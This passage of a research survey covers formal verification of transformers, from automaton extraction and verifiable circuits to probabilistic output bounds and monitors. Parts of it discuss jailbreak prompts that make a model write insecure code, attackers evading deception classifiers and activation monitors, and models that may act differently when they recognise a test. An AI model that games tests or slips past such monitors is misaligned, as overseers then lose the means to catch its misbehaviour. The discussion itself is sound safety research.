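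This restriction limits a run through 100 such states to at most 99 state changes, which could help a checker, but the theorem does not guarantee that the automaton is small. Bergsträßer and colleagues study hard-attention transformers that are equally limited because they break ties by choosing the earliest position. Such a transformer selects the matching label in the first row, so it cannot find the digit directly above. Deciding whether it accepts any text is in NEXPTIME instead of EXPSPACE-complete, but the only known general methods still take at least exponential time.

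*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax can also match hard attention bit for bit in single precision. The software subtracts the highest score from every score before taking exponentials. If all the other scores are at least 256 lower, their weights are too small for the format and become exactly 0. This requires a single highest score, but the counter has to pick the latest of many equal matches, so the EXPSPACE result does not automatically carry over to softmax.

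### From attention to a weighted automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, try to extract a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer with softmax attention. A weighted automaton has a number on each transition. It computes the value of a text by multiplying the numbers along each path the text can take and adding the products. The method rewrites attention as a recurrent network, then approximates that network with a weighted automaton.

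The first step comes from Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*. One can update attention's weighted average item by item while storing only the current average and the total weight. Suppose the first two values are 10 and 2, with weights 1 and 3. Their average is 4 and the total weight is 4. A third value of 0 with weight 4 brings the average down to 2. (Agarwal and colleagues divide by the total weight once more at the end, apparently by mistake.)

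But the weights depend on the query, which comes from the latest token. The next token's query might give the first two values weights of 3 and 1, making their average 8. The network can't work that out from the old average and total, so it has to recompute the average from the stored keys and values.

In a one-layer model without position information, the query depends only on the current token, so one could keep a separate average for every token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 averages for each attention head. This no longer works from the second layer on, because the query can depend on the whole text.

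The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every ending, each up to θ tokens long. Each entry is the network's output on that beginning followed by that ending. For parity, the table has only two different rows, one for beginnings with an even number of 1s and one for those with an odd number, so two states are enough. In general, the number of states is the rank of the table, which is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others by scaling and adding.

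With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially, and they have not tried the method on real transformers. Their guarantee is exact for texts of up to θ tokens and has an error term for longer texts, based on how probable such texts are. But filling in the table requires running the network on every text of up to 2θ tokens, so anyone checking a property of its output on those texts could read the answer from the table without an automaton.

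Raising θ might not help, because the rank may keep growing. One of the simplest attention heads attends equally to every position and outputs the fraction of 1s in the text. For a 1s followed by b 0s, the output is a/(a + b). The rank of a table of these fractions increases without limit as the table grows, so no finite weighted automaton can compute this function for all texts.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs follow roughly the same distribution as a given automaton's. The test needs only samples of the outputs, but the number required grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts of up to θ tokens.

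Zhang and colleagues used their recurrence for a more modest purpose, computing tighter bounds. If at most one of two words may change, separate ranges for their stored keys still allow both to change at once. The recurrence avoids some of this looseness. They applied it to a one-layer sentiment classifier, where an attacker could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. They certified the correct label under all such edits for 64.8% of test sentences, compared with at most 14.2% for the same model trained in other ways. Trying every edit showed that the true figure was 72.7%. This specification covers real sentences of different lengths, unlike a ball around word vectors, but the model was tiny and had no normalization.

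### Structure that could make checking easier

These theorems show that some transformers encode very hard problems, but training may never produce those transformers, so the theorems don't establish that a particular trained model is hard to check. Similarly, satisfiability is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that transformers are hard to train on automaton tasks, so results about what they can express overestimate what they learn. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether transformers learn such compact solutions.

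This is a fair reply, but a verifier would have to prove that a given model has the structure that makes it easy to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters. Their construction needs attention heads that can find a match arbitrarily far back and tell exponentially many labels apart, so removing either ability would block it.

One option is to limit how far back each head can look. If each head reads only the current position and the one before it, 100 cells per position give 10,000 combinations per layer. The output of twelve such layers depends on at most the last 13 tokens, which makes a finite model possible but prevents the transformer from using anything earlier in the text.

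Another option is to let heads look back any distance, but only for a few kinds of item. If a head looks for ten kinds, the automaton must remember which of them have occurred, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the order of their latest occurrences also matters, it needs about 9.9 million. Ten heads with separate lists of ten could bring the total back to 10³⁰ even without tracking order, so the checker would need properties that it can prove a few heads at a time.

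With softmax, the verifier also has to show that the head gives negligible total weight to the irrelevant tokens. If the right token's score is 10 higher than the others, each irrelevant token gets about 0.00005 times its weight. A thousand irrelevant tokens together get about 5% of the right token's weight, but a million get about 45 times as much as the right token. The proof therefore needs either a limit on the length of the text or a score gap so large that the other weights round to exactly 0.

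## What has been proved about transformers rebuilt from checkable parts?

A designer can guarantee that a transformer has a checkable structure by building it in. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) did this for one small mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model and proved four properties of it. Other researchers have left the network unchanged and used their understanding of how it works to shorten the proof. Both approaches have produced exact results, but only on very simple tasks.

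### Replacing the difficult parts

Somani first replaced softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts the same number from every attention score and sets negative results to 0. The number is whatever makes the resulting weights sum to 1. For the scores 1.2, 0.8 and −1, the number is 0.5 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, which solvers handle well. It also helps prevent many irrelevant tokens from together outweighing the relevant one. If one token's score is at least 1 higher than all the others, that token gets all the weight, however long the text is.

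GPT-2's feedforward layers use a smooth curve called GELU. Somani instead used LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant, so it has two linear pieces.

Normalization was harder to replace. A piecewise-linear substitute made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, so Somani removed normalization altogether. During 5,000 further training steps, each of the model's 25 normalization steps gradually switched from dividing by the vector's measured spread to dividing by a fixed number. Division by a fixed number is linear, so Somani could merge it into the weights of the next layer. Perplexity on web text was about 23.0 for an ordinary model trained in the same way and slightly worse, at 24.7, for the version with all three changes.

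Somani replaced selected heads with program heads to avoid multiplying queries by keys. A program head selects a position using a fixed rule about tokens and positions, such as choosing the latest quotation mark. Learned linear maps then carry information from that position. The selection is constant for any given prompt, so the head is linear. Transformer Programs make nearly the whole network discrete in this way, whereas Somani changed only the heads necessary for the proof.

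### Four properties of a circuit

The tasks are small decisions. In the quote task, the model has to close a quotation, and the test compares only the scores of the single and the double quotation mark. The bracket task is the same with square and curly brackets. Somani treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another. A circuit keeps some of these edges and sets the contributions of the rest to zero. The solver checks four properties of the circuit over a stated list of prompts:

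1. Equivalence: on every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
2. Invariance: prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same choice.
3. Edge necessity: for each edge, there is at least one prompt on which deleting that edge changes the choice.
4. Robustness: the choice stays the same if every entry of the final residual vector moves by up to ε.

Without normalization, robustness has an exact formula. The score of a token is u·r + b, where r is the final vector and u and b belong to the token. Suppose the right token leads the other by m, and their vectors are u and u′. Moving every entry of r by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most ε‖u − u′‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The choice is therefore safe for every ε below

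m/‖u − u′‖₁.

If the lead is 0.6 and u − u′ is (3, −2, 1), this radius is 0.1.

Somani began with a model of about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, in which each task has exactly 128 inputs. A solver proved all four properties for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. That model used the piecewise-linear substitute for normalization. In a retrained copy, however, the solver could not settle robustness for half of the inputs, even at an ε of 0.001, because the boxes around their activations crossed a border between linear pieces. A copy without normalization passed at every ε Somani tried.

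### A quote circuit in a model the size of GPT-2

Somani next searched for the same circuits in the larger model, choosing each circuit on one set of prompts and testing it on new ones. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512, but it had 340 edges and kept all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. A quote circuit with 17 edges was wrong on one of 512 prompts.

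Both tasks consist of finding the opening mark and copying its type. The circuits therefore differ because of how training happened to spread the two behaviours over the network, which nobody can infer from the task. The near misses also show how easily a circuit could pass a test but fail formal verification. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also attempts to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

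Since the search had not found a small exact circuit, Somani built one by replacing two attention heads from an earlier quote circuit with program heads. At first Somani retrained the whole model around them, but the model could then do the task without them. Even before retraining, the model had another way to do the task, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts with both original heads removed. Somani therefore trained only the linear maps inside the program heads and froze every other parameter. These maps have no effect when the heads are removed, so training them cannot have created a new way to do the task without the heads.

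One of the two heads was unnecessary. The final circuit has three edges, which run from the embedding to the first feedforward layer, from there to a single program head, and from the head to the choice of quotation mark. Somani proved all four properties for 1,280 prompts, half of which need one kind of mark and half the other. The smallest certified radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226. Each edge was necessary on 640 prompts. The finished model's perplexity was 25.6.

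The whole check took 66.61 seconds. Somani's earlier method, which gave the solver the full circuit as one large formula, took about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt, so setting up 1,280 prompts would have taken about a week. The faster method checks one prompt at a time. For each prompt, the program head's selection is fixed, and exact arithmetic determines whether each LeakyReLU's input is positive or negative. The remaining computation is linear, so the circuit reduces to two scores.

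### What the solver adds

There are only 1,280 prompts, so anyone could settle the first three properties by running the circuit on each one. Somani accepts that this is enough to compare the decisions, but argues that the framework also supplies robustness radii, counterexamples and an auditable record. The proof avoids rounding errors by using a copy of the circuit in exact fractions. However, it applies only to that copy, and the ordinary software's scores differed from the copy's by up to about 10⁻⁸.

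Robustness is the only one of the four properties that covers infinitely many activations. It applies at the end of the network, where only a linear map and a comparison remain, so it can be checked with the formula, without a search. In the GPT-2-sized experiment, the solver's search took no measurable time.

A solver is more useful for testing an explanation that might be wrong. In a separate experiment, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate a quote circuit, then searched for a program that matched the network. The program matched it on every example used to select the program, but the solver found an input, `! " !`, for which the program output a double quotation mark and the network output a single one.

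The GPT-2-sized proof is narrow in other ways too. It covers only the three-edge circuit, with the rest of the model set to zero. The evidence that the full model makes the same 1,280 choices comes from running it. The solver found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list. In terms of cells, Somani put a small box around each of 1,280 final activations and proved that the choice is constant inside each box. A finite model would also need a proof that other prompts lead into these boxes, and there is none.

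### Shorter proofs from understanding

Two years earlier, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) kept their networks unchanged and looked for shorter proofs about them. Each network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, no feedforward part and no normalization. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, few enough to run them all. The 151 networks they trained had an average accuracy of 0.9992.

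The attention head gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. This account was then used to design proofs that need less computation. Each proof gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that the network gets right.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy certified, on average |
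|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step below | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the input 50, 20, 7, 31. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must answer this correctly if it correctly answers simpler inputs made from 50, 31 and at most one of the other two numbers, such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. So the proof only needs to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ of these, or about 262,000. The proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

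The cubic proof would save far more time on longer inputs. With v possible tokens and k positions, the time needed to run every input grows exponentially with k, while the time needed for the cubic proof grows as v³k². For 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, v³k² is about 10²⁰, while the number of possible inputs is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. But the argument works only for a network with a single attention layer, and each further layer would need its own argument.

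The sub-cubic proof works with pairs instead of triples, so it must bound some quantities separately even though they vary together. Suppose the network's lead is the sum of 10y and z − 10y, with y and z each 0 or 1. The sum is z, so its minimum is 0. If a verifier minimises the two terms separately, it gets 0 + (−10) = −10. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way in bound propagation. The averaging step moves the average of the second term over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first term. The two terms become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their separate minimums add up to 0. Using this step in the right places raised the certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702.

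Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to certify less. They also found some evidence that a more faithful account of the network gives a tighter bound at the same proof length. This suggests that explanations can be compared by turning them into proofs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did this for networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Two earlier teams had explained these networks in incompatible ways. The paper turned both explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four approaches to explaining networks and considered compact proofs promising.

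### Small errors that nobody can explain

The details that a simple account of a network always leaves out may hardly affect the network's answers, but a proof has to allow for the worst effect they could have. Suppose an account leaves out 10,000 small terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the size of their sum will typically be about 1, but if they all have the same sign, it will be 100. The verifier has to allow for 100 unless it computes the true sum, which takes time, or finds a reason why the signs must balance.

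One of the sub-cubic proofs shows how severe this can be. The part of each network that carries the last number straight to the output, past the attention head, contributes almost nothing to performance. Gross and colleagues simplified this part and bounded what the simplification left out. With their better bound, the proof certified an accuracy of 0.633, but with a cruder one it certified only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

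Such errors can also compound, because the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. When the researchers replaced every matrix with a simplified version, the proof had to allow for the small errors in each reinforcing one another. The resulting bound on the error in the scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof certified nothing useful. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

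Near-discrete states could stop errors from building up between layers. If each layer multiplies any incoming error by up to 10 and adds up to 0.1 of its own, the error bound after four layers is 111.1. But if a codebook follows every layer and picks a different code only when an activation moves by more than 0.5, it removes each layer's error of up to 0.1, and the next layer starts from an exact vector.

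This works only if the verifier can prove that a single layer's error stays below 0.5. If the real error is 0.1 but the best available bound is 2, the verifier can't rule out a wrong code even at the first step. The failure with the four matrices was of this kind, and it happened inside a single attention head, where no codebook could be applied between one matrix and the next.

Discrete states could also help inside the head by making simplification unnecessary. With 64 possible numbers and the effect of position set aside, all the attention scores fit in a table of 4,096 entries, one for each pair, which a computer can fill in exactly. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would have 2.5 billion entries per head, which is still feasible. Heads in later layers receive activations instead of bare tokens, so a table is possible there only if the activations take a limited number of values,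 as they would after a strict codebook with few combinations. If the activations merely form clusters, each table entry becomes a range, and the verifier has to compute bounds again.

### Programs that count

Balanced brackets are beyond any finite automaton, but not beyond C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers designed to describe what transformers can do. It can keep counts that grow without limit, and a program for balanced brackets needs four lines:

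L = the number of [ so far
R = the number of ] so far
V = (L < R)
accept if V has never been true and L = R

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, built what they describe as the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is a stream of values. A count such as L becomes a variable that increases by 1 whenever the next symbol is [. An existing model checker, Kind2, then uses SMT solvers to search for a stream that breaks the required property. The counts have no upper limit, so Kind2 can't list all the states. Verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, so Kind2 may never reach an answer on some of them.

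Jiang and colleagues used the verifier to simplify programs. A random search proposes a smaller program, and Kind2 either proves that it accepts the same strings as the original or returns a string on which they differ. The search adds that string to its examples and tries again. Within a 300-second limit, this method found a provably equivalent program for 15 of 18 languages. For balanced brackets, it took 21 rounds, with 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking. When the search used only labelled examples, its program for balanced brackets classified 99.5% of new strings correctly.

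C-RASP can't express parity or the latch's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because transformers have trouble learning both. C-RASP is conjectured to express exactly the languages that transformers can learn from short strings and then handle correctly on longer ones.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a suitable program exists for each such language, and doesn't provide the program for a given set of weights. According to Jiang and colleagues, the known translations apply to a class of idealised transformers, and none works on a network trained in the ordinary way. They produce their own programs directly from labelled examples, without using a transformer. A trained network could label the examples, but then, as with extracted automata, the only evidence that the program matches the network would come from tests.

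### Do AI-written proofs change the cost?

AI can now do much of the work of devising the arguments in these proofs, as it did for the extracted controllers. In a much larger example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof, released on 20 November 2026, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

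The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs accepted the proof. One of them took about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), which shows that a huge proof can be quick to check.

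The proof soon became much shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same theorems and passed every check, including one that ran six proof checkers and took five hours.

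A project from earlier that month checked the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line, but only up to a height of 10⁸. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the developers as saying that this took 66 million lines of code and 240,000 processor hours. The full proof uses a general argument to cover every height in far fewer lines, much as the cubic proof avoids running all 16.8 million inputs.

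For neural networks, AI may reduce the work of writing a proof's general argument much more than the work of doing its computation. Gross and colleagues divide each of their proofs into these two parts. The argument shows that a certain calculation gives a valid bound for any network of the right design, and the computation carries out that calculation on one network's weights. An AI could write the argument and look for better ones, which might shorten the computation. But a computer still has to do the computation, and for a language model even the statement of the theorem would include billions of weights.

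Some true statements about a trained network may also have no proof of manageable length, even though the Riemann hypothesis turned out to have one of 76,000 lines. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. If they are right, then in any proof language the shortest proofs of some true properties of ReLU networks grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network, and a better AI can't shorten them. Trained networks may avoid this worst case, but the errors that Gross and colleagues could not explain suggest that some of a network's good behaviour may have no simple explanation.

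AI does weaken the assumption that a person must understand a network before anyone can write a compact proof about it. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof for human readers, which AI models helped to write, is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove, even though the Lean proof is complete. Similarly, a proof about a network would need to use the network's structure, but the account of that structure could be too long or too strange for anyone to read.

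### A turn away from full explanation

Such proofs would be easier to find if researchers fully understood how language models work, but the main laboratories have made that goal a lower priority. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed above all to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Another is the need to investigate cases where models have already misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

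These are decisions about priorities, and they don't show that a full explanation is impossible. They reflect the fact that partial knowledge is worth more for monitoring than for proof. A monitor that recognises some signs of deception can be useful even if most of the network is unexplained, whereas a compact proof has to assume the worst case for every unexplained part.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about explaining whole networks. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It attributes the apparent tangle in an early image model mainly to the model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer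 became easy to interpret. If language models are similar, researchers could describe far more of their mechanisms than Gross and colleagues had reason to expect in 2024. A proof would also need a limit on how far each neuron can depart from its description, including on untested inputs.

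## What could such guarantees say about a model's behaviour?

Several research groups have built finite models from states outside the network, treating the network itself as a box that returns probabilities or actions. They can do this because a language model's output is a sequence of tokens from a finite list, and many tasks move step by step between situations that a programmer can list. The groups can prove properties of networks with up to 70 billion parameters, though mostly for short answers to one prompt at a time.

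### Bounds on what a model will write

BEAVER (Wadhwa et al.) computes a range guaranteed to contain the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a check. Its states are partial responses, arranged in a tree that starts from the empty response. Each partial response has one branch for every possible next token, and running the network on it once gives the probabilities of all its branches.

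In their toy example, a model answers a request to list files with a shell command. A response fails the check if it contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. The first run gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` 0.05, `cat` 0.05 and an empty response 0.03. The program always expands the most probable unfinished response. After eight runs, it has found complete responses that pass, with a total probability of 0.58, and one that fails, with a probability of 0.09. Unfinished responses account for the remaining 0.33, so the probability of passing is between 0.58 and 0.91.

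The program can save time if the constraint is prefix-closed, which means that every beginning of an acceptable response is also acceptable. Once the beginning of a response breaks such a constraint, no continuation can satisfy it, so the program can immediately reject every response that starts with `rm` or `chmod`. In the example, this saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. A constraint that requires a full date, such as "2024-10-15", is not prefix-closed, because the beginning "2024" fails. The first version of BEAVER required prefix-closed constraints. The current version accepts any deterministic check on complete responses and uses early rejection only to save time.

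The program may also drop improbable tokens to save time and memory. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as if every response containing them would pass, so the range still accounts for them.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested the first version on 100 mathematics problems whose answers are formulas. A solver checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the correct one. Responses were limited to 32 tokens and each problem to 100 runs. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of a correct answer, alongside those from a baseline that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones.

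| Model | Random responses | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341–0.433 | 0.343–0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.356–0.704 | 0.395–0.439 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.384–0.541 | 0.404–0.426 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.430–0.552 | 0.435–0.454 |

A larger network makes each run use more compute but doesn't loosen the bounds. The method can also prove that a model is unsafe. For 50 of 204 programming tasks with a jailbreak added to the prompt, BEAVER proved that Llama 3.3 70B had more than a 10% chance of writing code that a security scanner would flag, while the baseline proved this for none.

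The main limit is the length of the response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can settle every partial response with a probability above ε in fewer runs than BEAVER, which needs fewer than 3,200 for responses of up to 32 tokens and an ε of 1%. But any single long response is improbable. If the most probable token always has a probability of 0.9, the response made up of those tokens has a probability of about 0.00003 after 100 tokens and 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000. BEAVER could still find early violations, but it could not list enough complete responses to prove that long ones usually pass.

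Near-discrete states could make long responses easier to verify. The tree treats every partial response as a separate state, even if two leave the network in almost the same condition. For parity, a tree of 20-symbol strings has about a million leaves, while the automaton has two states. If someone could prove that a set of cells is sound, a program could merge branches that lead to the same cell.

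Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, already use activations to search the tree, but only as a guide. They estimate a direction in activation space that separates harmful responses from harmless ones, then shift the model's activations along it to find harmful responses sooner. The bound is the sum of the probabilities the original model gives to those responses. It is valid even if the direction is a poor guide, because each response found is one the original model could produce.

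A lower bound on the probability of harmful output can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Random sampling gives an upper bound, though only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 samples include nothing harmful, the true probability is below about 0.53% with 99% confidence. This probability also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a guarantee for one temperature does not carry over to another.

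### Model checking of generated text

A model checker can check the order of events in a text as well as whether the finished text passes or fails. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMchecker, which builds a finite model whose states are the texts generated so far. Each state has a score that the user chooses, such as a count of male and female terms. LLMchecker then checks statements written in PCTL, a logic for probabilities over time, such as "the probability of ever reaching a biased text is below 1%".

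At each step, LLMchecker keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has k tokens. For Google's Gemma, three tokens are enough on average to reach 0.9. LLMchecker assigns the remaining probability to an end state and does not examine it. A verdict that biased text has probability 0 therefore applies only to the texts it kept. If every step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, the kept texts account for 35% of the total probability after ten steps and 12% after twenty.

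The same researchers later proved a limit on the error from omitting texts, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026). If the kept texts that satisfy a property have total probability p, and the omitted texts have total probability r, the true probability of the property lies between p and p + r. Their program omits tokens with a probability below 0.5%, texts with a probability below 0.01%, and texts that are unfinished after 20 tokens.

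The first model checked was a small GPT-2 that plans the manufacture of machine parts, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible part descriptions. The rule was that shaping operations come first and finishing operations last. The version with the most training data needed an average of 18 states per part, and none of the plans that the checking program kept broke the rule. But the program had set aside 2.6% of the probability on average, so the model's chance of producing a wrongly ordered plan could still average up to 2.6%. Another version got every test answer right even though 9.3% of its probability lay outside the kept plans.

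The second model has 87 million parameters and writes chemical formulas. Its finite models averaged 13,150 states and took about nine minutes per prompt to build and check. On the 90 prompts where the program found at least one valid molecule, valid molecules had an average probability of 8.4%, and complete but invalid ones had 16.4%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that the model reliably gives too much probability to invalid molecules. That conclusion is too strong, because the program left about three-quarters of the probability unclassified, and under their own theorem valid molecules could have up to 84%.

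### Model checking of decisions

When a language model controls something, the states to check can be those of the task. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked open models used this way in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of which are holes. The prompt gives the rules and the agent's position, and the model replies with a direction. The agent moves that way with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side.

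The program explores outwards from the first square, querying the model for a move on each new square. It skips squares that the agent can never reach by following the model's moves, which doesn't affect the result. The agent has to choose a move on only 11 squares, so at most 11 queries determine its behaviour in games of any length. A model checker can then compute the exact probability that the agent falls into a hole.

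The proof works because each prompt contains the complete state and a fixed random seed makes the model give the same answer to the same prompt. If the model could remember earlier moves, its answers could depend on the whole history, and 20 moves with three possible outcomes each could produce about 3.5 billion histories. The simulated lake's rules are also exact by definition, unlike a real lake's. The language models generally did worse than agents trained by conventional reinforcement learning, though the method would work the same way for better language models.

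### Clusters as a monitor

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds its states from a language model's internal activations, so it looks closer to the original proposal. It records activations on sample texts, reduces their number of dimensions and divides them into abstract states. It then estimates the probability of moving from one state to another, and scores each state by how well the model's behaviour meets some standard, such as truthfulness. A new response that passes through states with poor scores can trigger an alarm.

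In tests on three language models, LUNA detected adversarial attacks with an AUC of up to 83%. At best, then, a randomly chosen attack scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal input 83% of the time. Such a monitor can be useful alongside other safeguards, but its performance depended on how the researchers reduced the dimensions and divided the space, which recalls Kolen's objection to extracted automata. Because the transitions come from samples, even exact probabilities computed from LUNA's finite model would not be guarantees about the language model.

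### Forbidding a string and forbidding deception

Suppose a company wants its model never to print the password `k7k9`. It can easily specify this by requiring that, for every allowed prompt, no response the model can produce contains those four characters in a row. An automaton with five states can check any text by tracking how much of the password the latest characters match: nothing, `k`, `k7`, `k7k` or all of it.

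Taken literally, the specification is false for most language models. Softmax gives every token a positive probability (unless rounding makes it 0), so the model has some chance of printing any string. Nazeri and colleagues also note that the probability of harmful output is rarely exactly zero. The company could instead ask for a limit on the probability of printing the password, such as one in a billion. It could also run the automaton beside the model and block any token that would complete the password. That would guarantee the property for every prompt, and the proof would not need to analyse the network. The model could still spell the password backwards, because the specification doesn't forbid it.

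There is no such automaton for "does not deceive." Suppose a model that sells used cars writes, "This car has never been in an accident." To determine whether that is false, the checker needs facts about the world, in this case the car's history. If it is false, the model may have contradicted an accident report it had, or it may never have received the report. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the model had read or a label for what its internal states represent. "The previous owner reported no accidents" could be true and still mislead the buyer, so the specification would also have to describe what a buyer is likely to conclude.

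*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines safety more simply, as never making a false claim. As a definition of honesty, this would forbid innocent mistakes and allow misleading truths. The paper proves that, under its definitions, a system cannot be safe, trusted (assumed to be safe) and generally intelligent (always matching or exceeding human ability) all at once. The theorem does not rule out a safe and trusted system that falls short of people on a few tasks.

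### Labels that fit the samples

A developer could try to define deception through internal states. They would collect texts in which the model contradicts information it has and texts in which it doesn't, then train a classifier to tell their activations apart. They could then label a cell "deceptive" if the classifier flags any activation in it. "No allowed prompt leads to a deceptive cell" would be an exact specification. A checker might prove it, but the proof would only rule out activations the classifier flags, which may not include every case of deception.

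The classifier could fit its data perfectly and still miss deception. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 if the model is contradicting its information and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the text is about money and 0 if not. If every deceptive sample is about money and no honest sample is, a and b are equal throughout the data, so the rules a > 0.5, b > 0.5 and a + b > 1 all classify the samples perfectly. But if an attacker gets the model to deceive someone about medicine, a is 1 and b is 0, and only a > 0.5 detects the deception. More samples of the original kind would not help the developer choose the right rule, because all three rules would classify those correctly too.

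One sample of medical deception would resolve this case, but real activations have hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker can search for a combination that the samples don't cover. A verifier could find an activation on which two classifiers disagree, much as Somani's solver found an input on which a program and a network disagreed, but it could not determine which classifier was right about deception.

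*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests have the same weakness. It notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. It also warns that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. If so, labels based on its behaviour in tests might not apply in use.

A second detector helps less when it misses the same cases as the first. If two detectors each miss one case in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Detectors trained on the same samples are likely to miss some of the same cases, though, and an attacker would look for those.

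### The case for quantitative guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide the kind of evidence that regulators already require for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues count a 2023 proposal by two of the group, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, as a central example of the approach.

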